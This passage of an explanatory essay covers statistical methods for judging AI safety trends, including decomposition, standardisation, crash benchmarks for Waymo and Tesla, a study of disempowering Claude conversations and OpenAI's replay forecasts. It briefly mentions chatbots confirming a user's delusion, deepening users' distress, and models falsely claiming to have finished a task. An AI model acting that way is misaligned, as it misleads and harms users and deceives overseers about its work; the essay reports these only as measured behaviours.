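This method is useful for small products because it needs only the product's mix and its total number of harms. If a new service has 30 confirmed harms, that is too few to estimate a reliable rate for each of 20 strata, but enough to estimate one overall ratio with a margin of error of roughly 36%. Giesecke and Jann, in *Decomposition methods*, note that direct and indirect standardisation are the demographic and epidemiological counterparts of the methods economists use to analyse wage gaps.

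The drawback is that each product's ratio uses its own mix, so ratios for different products should not be ranked against each other. The two invented products below use January's chatbot as the reference.

| | Technical share | Technical rate | Personal rate | Observed rate | Expected rate | Ratio | Rate on January's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 95% | 2.0 | 20 | 2.90 | 1.95 | 1.49 | 9.2 |
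| Product B | 50% | 2.2 | 21 | 11.60 | 10.50 | 1.10 | 9.7 |

Product B is more dangerous than Product A for both kinds of conversation, but its ratio is much lower. Both products have at least twice the reference rate for technical conversations. Technical conversations account for almost half of Product A's expected harms but only about 5% of Product B's, so the high technical rate raises A's ratio much more than B's. Direct standardisation on January's mix correctly ranks Product B as more dangerous. Each ratio is still a fair comparison between that product and the reference.

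### Opposite changes with the same mix

The rate effect is a sum, so a small total can hide large changes that nearly cancel. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) found this in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, a study of whether reducing one bias worsens others, which they call bias spillover. They trained three small language models to avoid gender bias, then tested them for bias about other characteristics, including age, religion and physical appearance.

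They used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. Half the questions are ambiguous, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. For example, a question might describe two preschool teachers, a man and a woman, and ask which is bad at the job. The other half add enough information to identify the right answer.

After the training, pooled accuracy rose for every characteristic in all three models. But accuracy on ambiguous questions about physical appearance fell in all three, by 11.0 percentage points for Mistral 7B, 14.3 for Llama 3.1 8B and 2.4 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The full figures for Llama were as follows.

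| Physical appearance, Llama 3.1 8B | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions | 57.60% | 43.26% | −14.34 |
| Questions with enough information | 67.95% | 88.20% | +20.25 |
| All questions | 62.76% | 65.74% | +2.98 |

Llama became much more likely to commit to an answer, which improved its results on questions that contained an answer and worsened them on questions that didn't. The questions were split evenly between these two types both before and after, so the mix effect is zero and the pooled gain is the average of a large loss and a larger gain. Paraschou and colleagues call this Simpson's paradox, but the paradox depends mainly on a change in mix, which didn't happen here.

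A 50/50 split is also a choice of weights. If more than about 59% of real users' questions were ambiguous, the same two changes would lower Llama's overall accuracy. A developer that tests on a balanced benchmark should therefore find out how common each kind of question is in its own traffic.

Before the training, Mistral often failed to answer in the required format, and the study's accuracy figures leave those failures out. Counting them as wrong would reduce Mistral's decline on ambiguous questions about appearance from 11.0 points to about 7.6. One of the p-values printed for Qwen is above 1, which is impossible, so the significance tests deserve caution. The training and test questions also came from the same benchmark. Llama's decline is too large for these problems to explain, but it is weak evidence about the much larger models behind commercial chatbots.

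### Choosing the strata

The results of decomposition and standardisation depend on how the strata are defined. An operator should write down its strata before looking at the results, because a team that can split its data in hundreds of ways can probably find one that makes the trend look better. It should also keep the rules for sorting cases into strata fixed, since relabelling mild personal conversations as technical could create most of the apparent rise in the chatbot example.

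The strata should differ in risk. Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman (2018), in *Can you Trust the Trend?*, prove that a variable can produce a reversal only if its distribution changes along with the trend and the outcome differs between its values. Both conditions also follow from Kitagawa's formula, in which the mix effect is zero if no share changes or if every stratum has the same average rate. For a chatbot, it is reasonable to stratify by topic, language, age and length of membership. For driverless cars, place and time of day matter most. A stratum with a stable share may still need to be reported separately if the people in it are especially vulnerable.

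Length of membership is easy to overlook when checking for a change in mix. Alipourfard and colleagues describe a study of Reddit in which the average comment got shorter over time, even though comments got longer within every group of users who joined in the same year. Earlier members wrote longer comments, and newcomers gradually outnumbered them.

Each stratum must also contain roughly 96 harmful cases for an analyst to estimate its rate to within about 20% either way. At July's rates, finding that many means checking about 37,000 personal conversations by hand, or 640,000 technical ones. An operator that crosses 20 topics with 10 languages, 4 age bands and 2 apps will have 1,600 strata. If it checks 20,000 conversations by hand, it will find about 11 harmful ones, so nearly every stratum will show no harmful cases.

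### How adjusting for distress can hide harm

A stratum must not depend on anything that the model under study may have caused. This rules out adjusting for how distressed users are, even though distressed users come to harm more often, because the model may have contributed to their distress.

Suppose an operator randomly assigns 100,000 users to an old model and 100,000 to a new one. Afterwards, a classifier labels each user as calm or distressed based on the transcripts.

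| | Users, old model | Harmed | Users, new model | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 20,000 | 320 (1.6%) |
| Calm | 90,000 | 90 (0.1%) | 80,000 | 72 (0.09%) |
| All | 100,000 | 290 (0.29%) | 100,000 | 392 (0.39%) |

In this example, the new model pushed 10,000 users into distress, raising their risk of harm from 0.18% to 1.2%. Everyone else's risk stayed the same, so the new model harmed 102 more people than the old one. Yet the harm rate fell among both distressed and calm users. The new model's rate is 0.24% when standardised to the old model's mix of users, an apparent improvement of 17%. A decomposition would attribute the increase in harm to an influx of distressed users, even though the model caused their distress.

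Distress is a mediator here, as topic was in the helpline example. Moving 10,000 users from the calm group to the distressed group also lowers the rate in both groups, as moving patients between cancer stages raised survival in both stages.

To adjust for the change in mix, the operator should use information recorded before the new model could have influenced it, such as risk scores saved before a safeguard starts. For a new user, this could be the first message, written before the model has replied. For an existing user, the information should be older, because the first message of today's conversation may reflect what the model wrote yesterday. If the operator has no such information, it's safer to report the unadjusted comparison alongside the adjusted one and explain why the adjusted one may be too favourable.

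### Small strata and uncertain rates

Standardisation can make an estimate less certain, because the fixed mix may give a lot of weight to a stratum with little data. Suppose the operator checks a random 60,000 of July's conversations by hand, of which 50,000 are technical and 10,000 are personal. If $W_k$ is the share of stratum $k$ in the fixed mix, $n_k$ the number of conversations checked and $h_k$ the number found harmful, the margin of error is approximately

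$$\pm\,1.96\,\sqrt{\sum_k W_k^2\,\frac{h_k}{n_k^2}} .$$

July's ordinary rate of 5.6 then has a margin of about 1.9 per 10,000. On January's mix the rate is 11.3 and the margin is about 4.1, mostly because the small sample of personal conversations now has a weight of 40%. Checking 30,000 conversations of each kind would cut that margin to about 2.5 with the same amount of work. An operator that knows which fixed mix it will use should therefore choose the sample size for each stratum instead of drawing one random sample from all conversations. Its margin for the rate effect should also include the uncertainty from both periods and from the classifier's error rates.

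*Shrinkage* reduces the noise in small strata by pulling each stratum's rate towards the rate of similar strata. A simple version is

$$\tilde r_k = \frac{h_k + m\,r_0}{n_k + m},$$

where $r_0$ is the rate in similar strata and $m$ sets the strength of the pull. Suppose a stratum has 4 harmful conversations among 2,000, or 20 per 10,000, and similar strata average 5. With $m = 6{,}000$, the estimate falls to 8.75. If the stratum had 400 harmful conversations among 200,000, the same formula would give 19.6, because there would be far more evidence that its rate really was high. Analysts usually estimate $m$ from the data, and it should be smaller when the true rates of similar strata differ widely.

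Shrinkage is sensible when a dashboard has to show many small groups, but it can hide a group that really is at high risk. Four harmful conversations in a small language community may be the first sign of a broken safeguard, so the report should show the raw count next to the shrunken rate.

A subtler mistake is to pull each stratum's rate towards the aggregate rate for that period. Suppose a small group of users has a rate of 20 in both January and July, and the formula moves it halfway to the aggregate. The group's estimate falls from 14.3 to 12.8, even though its rate hasn't changed, because the change in mix lowered the aggregate. Pulling towards other strata with similar risks largely avoids this.

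### Differences inside a stratum and automated searches

The rate effect includes every change that the strata don't capture. Suppose the personal stratum contains ordinary advice, with 10 harmful conversations per 10,000, and crises, with 40. If crises grow from a third of personal conversations to just over half, the personal rate rises from 20 to 26. This matches the increase in the example, but it would happen without any change in how the chatbot handled either kind of conversation. The decomposition would count the increase as a rate effect, although it came from a change in the mix of personal conversations.

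Economists face a similar problem when they compare men's and women's wages. They can calculate how much of the gap is associated with differences in education, experience and occupation, but the unexplained remainder doesn't measure discrimination, because it also includes the effects of anything the data left out. Likewise, a rate effect should prompt an investigation of the model, but it doesn't prove that the model got worse.

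Software can look for strata that matter. An algorithm by Alipourfard and colleagues first tests whether an outcome rises or falls with one variable in the whole dataset. It then divides the data into bins by a second variable and repeats the test in each bin. A bin scores +1 if its trend is significantly upward, −1 if it is significantly downward and 0 otherwise. If the average score and the overall trend have different signs, the algorithm reports a possible Simpson's paradox. The researchers tried it on data covering 9.6 million questions from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. It confirmed a known case, about how the quality of people's answers declines over a session, and found several new ones.

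A safety team could use such a search to generate ideas, but it should not treat the results as findings. With 20 variables there are 380 pairs to test, and some will look interesting by chance. The algorithm also counts every bin equally, regardless of size. If all the bins are too small to show a significant trend, their average sign is zero, and the algorithm reports a paradox when the only problem is too little data. It would also miss a case in which the aggregate rate rose by 3% while the stratum rates rose by 30% and 50%, because all the signs agree.

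The algorithm also can't identify which variables the model has affected, so it could easily select one of them, such as distress, for adjustment. The team should remove these variables first, run the search on half of the data, and check any findings against the other half.

### Rising disempowerment in rated Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few published chatbot safety trends that are broken down by topic. The paper studies *disempowerment potential*, the potential for a conversation with Claude to lead a person to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. A severe example would be Claude confirming a user's delusion that the government is plotting against them.

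The researchers used one Claude model to screen out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, and a stronger one to rate the rest from "none" to "severe". Over 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. Of 1.5 million consumer conversations from a week in December 2025, 0.076% had severe potential for false beliefs. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Software development made up around 40% of use. Because the rates differ so much between topics, even a modest change in the mix of topics could change the overall rate.

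Anthropic keeps conversations longer when users rate them with a thumbs up or thumbs down, so the researchers used rated conversations to study the trend. They classified 563,612 of them from October 2024 to November 2025, with about 42,857 from each full month. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. Signs of vulnerability, such as a personal crisis or social isolation, also became more common. By November, about 4% of rated conversations showed moderate vulnerability.

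The six topics with the highest rates, which included mental health and personal relationships, all made up a growing share of rated conversations, so the change in mix was pushing the aggregate rate up. But the rates within these topics rose too. If only the mix had changed, each topic's rate would have stayed roughly level, so the shift between topics cannot explain the whole increase.

The increase probably extended beyond those six topics. Across months, the correlation between software's share of rated conversations and its disempowerment rate was −0.92. Software's share fell over the period, which suggests that its rate rose. For mental health, the correlation was +0.92. Sharma and colleagues say the positive correlations in high-risk topics are consistent with users preferring such conversations, though they cannot rule out other explanations. These correlations are weak evidence about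 preferences, because any two series that rise or fall steadily over 14 months will be strongly correlated.

The study reports the changes in topic shares and topic rates but doesn't divide the total rise between them. An exact Kitagawa decomposition would require each conversation to have a single topic, but the researchers allowed more than one.

Even a perfect split by topic would not correct for changes in who gives feedback. Suppose people have 100,000 conversations about mental health in each of two periods, 5,000 of them with disempowerment potential. In the first period, users rate 2% of all conversations, so 100 of the 2,000 rated conversations, or 5%, have disempowerment potential. In the second, users still rate 2% of those 5,000 but only 1% of the others, so the share is 100 of 1,050, or 9.5%. The rate among rated conversations has almost doubled, although the rate among all mental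 health conversations is still 5%.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that as Claude improved, fewer people may have pressed thumbs down over failures at basic tasks, which would leave disempowering conversations as a larger part of the feedback. The share of positive ratings did rise, from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. But this seems too small a change to explain a sharp increase. By a rough calculation, if the number of positive ratings had stayed the same and only complaints had dropped, total ratings would have fallen by about 10%, and the disempowerment rate would have risen by 11% at most. A rise in the proportion of vulnerable people among those giving feedback could have had a much larger effect, and we can't use the ratings to put an upper limit on it.

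The growth in vulnerability is also hard to interpret. Users may have become more comfortable describing their problems, or the people who give feedback may have changed. The researchers think it less likely that users' lives were getting worse. Adjusting for vulnerability would not fully separate the change in mix from the change in risk, because the classifier judged vulnerability from the whole transcript, including Claude's replies. If some of those replies deepened a user's crisis, the adjustment would remove part of that harm from the estimate.

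The sharpest rise came around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise continued gradually over several months, and a change caused by the new models alone should have been more sudden. Sharma and colleagues think it probably had several causes. The published confidence intervals don't help distinguish between them. The researchers calculated the intervals by resampling the rated conversations, so they show how much the figures might vary by chance, but not whether a different kind of person had started to press the button.

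Anthropic could avoid the feedback problem in future by classifying a random sample of all conversations each month and keeping the ratings and topics after it deletes the text. A change in who uses Claude could still affect the monthly ratings, so to compare the models, Anthropic would need to give the old and new versions the same recorded conversations.

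## Compare with a benchmark exposed to the same conditions

Decomposition and standardisation can show whether a product has become riskier, but not whether people would be safer without it. That requires a *benchmark*, the rate among people who do the same thing in the same conditions without the product. Automated driving offers the best examples, because police record human drivers' crashes and governments estimate how far people drive.

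### How road, place and hour change crash risk

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its paper *Not All Miles are Equal* (July 2026) reports human crash rates in the 50 most populous urban areas of the United States. On surface streets (all roads except freeways), drivers in Memphis had fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. A single national average would be about three times Boston's rate and a third of Memphis's. Across all 50 areas, the fatal crash rate was 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways, which have no junctions and few pedestrians.

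Human drivers' crash rates on freeways also vary by city. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, estimated 0.7 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 2.4 in Atlanta. A driverless taxi service with 1.5 injury crashes per million freeway miles would look 38% safer than human drivers if compared with Atlanta's rate, but more than twice as dangerous if compared with Phoenix's.

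Crash rates also depend on the hour, because more drivers are drunk or tired late at night. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, found that human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. were 2.00 to 4.82 times the average on weekdays and 2.67 to 6.23 times the average at weekends. People drive only 1.5% of their miles overnight, so these hours barely affect the human average, but Waymo's taxis drive about four times that share of their miles overnight.

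Waymo employees wrote all of these studies and devised the method described next. A higher human benchmark makes the company look better, so the adjustments deserve a close check.

### Waymo's method, step by step

Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, divide each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres. For each cell, they count the passenger vehicles that police recorded in surface-street crashes in 2022. They estimate human mileage by multiplying each road's traffic by its length, and they split a road's miles between cells if it crosses more than one. Dividing crashes by miles gives the human crash rate $\lambda_s$ in cell $s$. They then average these rates, weighting each by the miles $m_s$ that Waymo's cars drove in that cell:

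$$\text{benchmark} = \frac{\sum_s m_s\,\lambda_s}{\sum_s m_s}.$$

This is direct standardisation with Waymo's mix of places as the fixed mix. It estimates the crash rate human drivers would have had if they had spread their miles around the county as Waymo did.

The same formula works for time of day. Chen and colleagues applied it in San Francisco, where they had 2016 data on human mileage by time of day. These are the figures for crashes in which an airbag went off.

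| Time of day | Share of Waymo's miles | Share of human miles | Human crash rate (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 a.m. | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.87 |
| 6–9 a.m. | 9.0% | 14.9% | 0.52 |
| 9 a.m.–3:30 p.m. | 15.7% | 37.9% | 0.87 |
| 3:30–6:30 p.m. | 29.2% | 20.4% | 0.85 |
| 6:30 p.m.–3 a.m. | 40.5% | 24.1% | 1.52 |

Weighting the last column by Waymo's miles gives about 1.15 (the paper's figure is 1.16, calculated from unrounded numbers). If human drivers had driven at the same hours as Waymo, they would have had roughly 15% more of these crashes per mile.

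Place made a bigger difference. Adjusting for it raised the human rate of police-reported crashes in San Francisco from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles, an increase of 38%. The increase was 14% in the county around Phoenix and 21% in Los Angeles. The adjustment doesn't always help Waymo, though, since it made almost no difference for serious injuries in Los Angeles.

Analysts have to update the weights as a service grows. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with relatively few crashes, and the adjustment initially lowered the benchmark. It raised the benchmark after the service expanded into the busier north-east of the city. Waymo would have seemed to get worse against a fixed citywide benchmark as it moved into busier streets, even if its cars drove just as well as before.

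The method doesn't correct for every difference in driving conditions. If Waymo's cars use the busiest streets within a cell, the benchmark will be too low, which is unfair to Waymo. On the other hand, Waymo suspends service in the worst fog, rain and blowing sand, while human crash rates include those conditions. There are no data on human mileage by weather to correct for this, but Chen and colleagues think such conditions are fairly rare where Waymo operates.

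### Waymo's estimated reductions

The time-of-day study by Scanlon and colleagues adjusted for place, hour and day of the week, using traffic data from Inrix. It covered 127 million driverless Waymo miles up to September 2025 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Human drivers with Waymo's mix of places and times would have had 1.41 to 1.71 times the crash rate of the overall driving population. Waymo's rates were well below this matched benchmark.

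| Crashes with | Waymo's rate compared with matched human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% lower |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 86% lower | 80% to 93% lower |
| Serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78% to 100% lower |

Without the matching, Waymo's injury crash rate would still have been about 69% to 75% lower than the human rate, so the matching changes only the size of Waymo's advantage.

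Waymo calculates that its cars had 359 fewer injury crashes over those 127 million miles than matched human drivers would have had, and that 189 of these avoided crashes (53%) would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. The total therefore also depends on when customers ride. If they took a larger share of their trips by day, the cars would prevent fewer crashes per million miles even if they drove no worse.

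Correcting the benchmark for unreported crashes matters almost as much as matching the conditions. About 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on its safety data page to allow for them. The page lists 0.71 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo up to December 2025 and a benchmark of 3.90, a reduction of 82%. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.65 and the reduction about 73%. The correction is reasonable, but it uses a national estimate, and under-reporting may differ between cities. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for airbag crashes or serious injuries in this way, and its reductions for those are at least as large.

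The comparison also depends on which human drivers are in the benchmark. Waymo's benchmark includes people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. That is appropriate for estimating what would happen if Waymo replaced a typical mile of driving, but many of its late-night passengers might otherwise have taken a taxi with a sober driver. The freeway study by Scanlon and colleagues cites an estimate that sober, rested, attentive and cautious drivers crash at two-thirds the rate of all drivers. If that ratio held for injury crashes in Waymo's cities, Waymo's reduction in those crashes would shrink from 82% to about 73%. The gap between sober and average drivers is probably wider at night, so the true reduction could be even smaller.

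### Independent checks

The strongest outside evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same four urban areas, excluding freeways. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). Its injury crash rate was 81% lower.

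The researchers spent most of their effort deciding which crashes to count. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, while people often don't report real crashes to the police. So the researchers read the companies' descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident. Of 372 driverless Waymo crashes, they judged 25 reportable and 39 possibly reportable, and counted both groups.

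| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| Clearly or possibly reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| All | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |

The study's conclusion therefore depends on the researchers' judgement, but only a large error would overturn it. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes. Its advantage would disappear only if 139 of the 308 Waymo crashes that the researchers dismissed were in fact reportable. Across all the companies in the study, the reports mentioned police involvement in only 16% of the dismissed crashes.

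The IIHS benchmark is simpler than Waymo's and does not adjust for neighbourhood or time of day. This matters most in San Francisco, where the IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in the city. Waymo's rate there was 1.56 per million miles, and its apparent advantage varies greatly with the benchmark.

| Human benchmark for San Francisco | Crashes per million miles | Waymo's rate is lower by |
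|---|---|---|
| Whole urban area (Teoh and colleagues) | 2.40 | 35% |
| San Francisco county (Chen and colleagues) | 5.86 | 73% |
| County, adjusted to where Waymo drove (Chen and colleagues) | 8.08 | 81% |

The last two comparisons are rough because the studies cover different years and define crashes slightly differently. But Waymo's cars and crashes are the same in every row. The mix of cities matters much less, since weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's miles there changes the overall reduction only from 68% to 67%.

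Part of the 81% reduction in injury crashes arises because 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the counted crashes had nobody inside to injure. Teoh and colleagues point out that this is a real benefit to the public, but that driverless taxis could cancel it out if they add traffic to the roads. A per-mile rate can't measure this effect, because the extra miles also increase the denominator.

The study also provides little evidence about deaths. No Waymo vehicle in the study had a fatal crash, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.1 over the same distance. Even if Waymo vehicles were as dangerous as human drivers, they would have had a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes.

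The check is not fully independent either. Waymo supplied the mileage, the companies supplied the crash descriptions, and two of the researchers had co-written a checklist for such studies with Waymo staff. Still, the researchers chose their own benchmark and judged the crashes themselves, and their result agrees with Waymo's in direction. Teoh and Kidd had also found a 64% lower crash rate in a 2017 study of the Google project that became Waymo.

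Nobody can run the same check on Waymo's competitors. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report their crashes but not their miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

### Tesla's driver-assistance figures

Tesla's Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver has to keep watching the road. In quarterly figures that Tesla published from 2018, cars using Autopilot crashed less often per mile than Teslas that people drove themselves with safety features such as automatic emergency braking switched on. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, examined these figures up to March 2021 and found an average difference of 43%.

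Drivers used Autopilot mostly on freeways. In a study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, which Goodall treated as freeways. The share for manual driving was 30%. In a separate study of 3,500 American drivers, crashes were 2.01 times as frequent per mile on other roads as on freeways, and 28% of miles were on freeways. Goodall used that 28% as the common mix. For the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot's reported rate of 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles becomes

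$$23.9 \times \frac{0.28 + 0.72\times 2.01}{0.93 + 0.07\times 2.01} \approx 38.6 .$$

The manual rate changes only slightly, from 48.8 to 49.5, because those drivers' mix of roads was already close to the common mix. Autopilot's advantage in that quarter therefore falls from 51% to 22%. Over all eleven quarters, its average advantage falls from 43% to 10%, and in two quarters Autopilot has the higher adjusted rate.

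Goodall also adjusted for age, because Tesla owners included few of the young drivers who crash most often. The adjustment raised Tesla's crash rates by about 11%. It doesn't change the comparison between Autopilot and manual driving, because Goodall assumed the same ages for both, but it would matter in a comparison with all American drivers.

The 10% figure is uncertain. Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, while Goodall's ratio of 2.01 covers a broader set of crashes that he considered the closest match. For airbag crashes alone, the rates in the larger study were 29 per 100 million miles on freeways and 26 on other roads. With those rates, Autopilot's average advantage would be about 47%, slightly more than Tesla's own figures suggested. But these rates come from only about nine airbag crashes, far too few to rely on. Goodall's adjustment shows only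 that road type could explain most of the difference.

Tesla now publishes figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable system that still requires an attentive driver. Tesla estimates a "U.S. average" by dividing national vehicle mileage by the number of vehicles in crashes, as estimated from a federal sample. It acknowledges that the federal data don't separate highways from other roads in a way that is directly comparable with its own data.

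Tesla's own figures show why the U.S. average is a poor benchmark. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) reports that Teslas driven manually, without active safety features, went about 855,000 miles per major collision, compared with 660,000 for the U.S. average, which makes their collision rate 23% lower. Newer cars, different drivers or easier roads could all contribute to that gap. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman objects that the U.S. average represents cars more than 12 years old, and argues that none of Tesla's headline claims withstands scrutiny. A letter from Senator Markey's office also questions Tesla's safety claims. It mentions a claim of "85% less crashes" based on a revised method, and cites a Reuters investigation from May 2026 into why people who train Tesla's AI distrust its safety statistics.

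Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard makes a fairer comparison, between the system and manually driven Teslas with active safety features on each class of road. It reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile. According to the trade newsletter EVwire, the reduction was 44.7% on highways and 40.3% on local streets. European figures from April to July 2026, reported by EVwire (2026), show no highway collisions in 26.0 million miles with the system on. At the rate for manually driven Teslas, there would have been between eight and nine.

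These comparisons largely account for car age and road type, but drivers still choose when to switch the system on. If they take over in heavy rain or before a difficult exit, those harder miles count as manual driving, whatever the class of road. The figures also measure the system and its human supervisor together, so they can't show how safe the system would be alone.

### How the 2025 reporting change broke the series

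Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles under a Standing General Order. At first, the order covered almost any physical contact. IIHS gives the example of a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 introduced property damage thresholds closer to those for reporting a crash to the police.

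The total number of reported crashes could therefore fall in mid-2025 even if the cars drove no differently. The IIHS researchers judged 308 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes too minor to report to the police. If the new rule had excluded exactly those crashes, Waymo's count would have fallen by 83%. The actual drop is unlikely to match that figure, because the rule's thresholds differ from the researchers' test.

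An analyst can keep the series comparable by applying the narrower definition to the older reports. Applying the broader definition to the newer reports is impossible with public data, because companies no longer have to report the minor incidents. An analyst can also use outcomes that both versions of the order cover. Waymo's 127 million miles include driving after the amendment, but its main results count injuries and airbag deployments, which companies must still report.

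When a regulator plans such a change, it can ask companies to report under both definitions for a few months so that analysts can measure the resulting break in the data. Companies that change their own definitions should do the same. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) records that Tesla revised its past reports in January 2022 to fit new categories and correct some double counting. Publishing the old and new figures side by side lets readers tell a revision from a change in safety.

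### The missing benchmark for chatbots

Chatbot evaluators don't have records comparable to the police and traffic records that Waymo uses. Suppose an operator finds that 30 in 10,000 people who discuss suicidal thoughts with its chatbot attempt suicide within a month. The rate among the general population would be a worse benchmark than Tesla's U.S. average, because most people are not in crisis. The operator would need the rate among people of similar ages, at similar times, who had equally serious thoughts but didn't use a chatbot. No one has a full count of those people, and many of them never tell anyone about their thoughts.

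Helpline or clinic records could supply part of the answer, but the people in them have already found human help, while someone who talks to a chatbot at 3 a.m. might otherwise have had none. The outcomes for both groups would also have to come from the same source. If the operator counted its users' crises from chat transcripts and the comparison group's from hospital records, the comparison would have the same mismatch as one between company and police crash reports.

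Even a well-matched benchmark could miss harm if the system affects the conditions used for matching. Waymo's cars don't cause trips to happen later at night or in more dangerous neighbourhoods, so matching on hour and place doesn't hide harm. But a chatbot may push someone into a crisis, as in the earlier distress example, so the operator would have to match people on their condition before they first used it or randomly assign some people to go without it.

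## Replay the same conversations through the old and the new model

A chatbot operator can find out how a different model would have answered its users through *replay*, which means giving recorded conversations to that model and grading its new responses. If two models answer the same conversations, a difference between their safety rates can't come from a change in who uses the product or what they ask.

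### How replay works

OpenAI calls its version Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps.

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message (the *prefix*) and delete everything after it.
2. Have the candidate model write the next response, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
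3. Search the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and grade the responses. The share that misbehave is the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the result with the forecast.

The last step is what sets this apart from most safety tests, because it lets the operator find out how wrong its forecast was.

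### Crossing two models with two sets of conversations

In an earlier example, the rate of harmful personal conversations rose from 20 per 10,000 with January's model to 26 with July's, but July's users were more troubled, and nobody could tell what the rate would have been if January's model had served them. Replay can estimate that rate. Suppose it gives these results, in harmful responses per 10,000 conversations.

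| | January's conversations | July's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| January's model | 20 | 30 |
| July's model | 17 | 26 |

July's model does better on both sets of conversations, by 3 and by 4. July's conversations are harder for both models, by 10 and by 9. Let $r(X \to Y)$ be the rate when model $X$ answers conversations recorded with model $Y$, and let $O$ and $N$ stand for the old and new models. Averaging as in Kitagawa's formula gives

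$$\text{model effect} = \tfrac12\big[r(N\to O)-r(O\to O)\big]+\tfrac12\big[r(N\to N)-r(O\to N)\big] = -3.5,$$

$$\text{input effect} = \tfrac12\big[r(O\to N)-r(O\to O)\big]+\tfrac12\big[r(N\to N)-r(N\to O)\big] = +9.5.$$

The two add up to the observed rise of 6, which a decomposition by topic would have counted entirely as a rate effect.

Before release, the operator has only the January column, so it can compare the models on past users' conversations but can't see how much the conversations will change.

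The input effect can depend on the model, because July's conversations include earlier replies from July's model, and those replies may have distressed users. As with the earlier adjustment for distress, the operator can check for this by repeating the comparison on new users' first messages.

OpenAI now uses the January-column comparison before launches. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed conversations recorded with GPT-5.5 through both that model and the new one, GPT-5.6 Sol. It forecast that the new model would produce about as much disallowed content overall as the old one. Sexual content that breaks OpenAI's rules would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and poor responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. The significance test allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm in each category, with no correction for testing several, so one of these two changes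 could easily be due to chance.

### Testing the forecasts on GPT-5.4

The main study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task. Another model graded the responses, so the forecasts and the observed rates both include its errors.

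The sample left out business accounts, software that calls the model directly, conversations with attached files, and users who had opted out of data use. The forecasts therefore provide little evidence about those groups.

The team registered its forecasts before the release of GPT-5.4 in March, then improved the replay software and registered new ones in April. Williams and colleagues say nobody on the team had looked at the observed rates by then. This protects against adjusting the forecasts to fit the results, but the April forecasts came after the release, so they are not quite the pre-release predictions the paper's title suggests.

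They compared replay with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's hard-prompt tests, which consist of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that each rate would stay the same as in the previous deployment.

Replay was much better than the hard-prompt tests at predicting the direction of larger changes. Across the launches of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the hard-prompt tests did so in 7.

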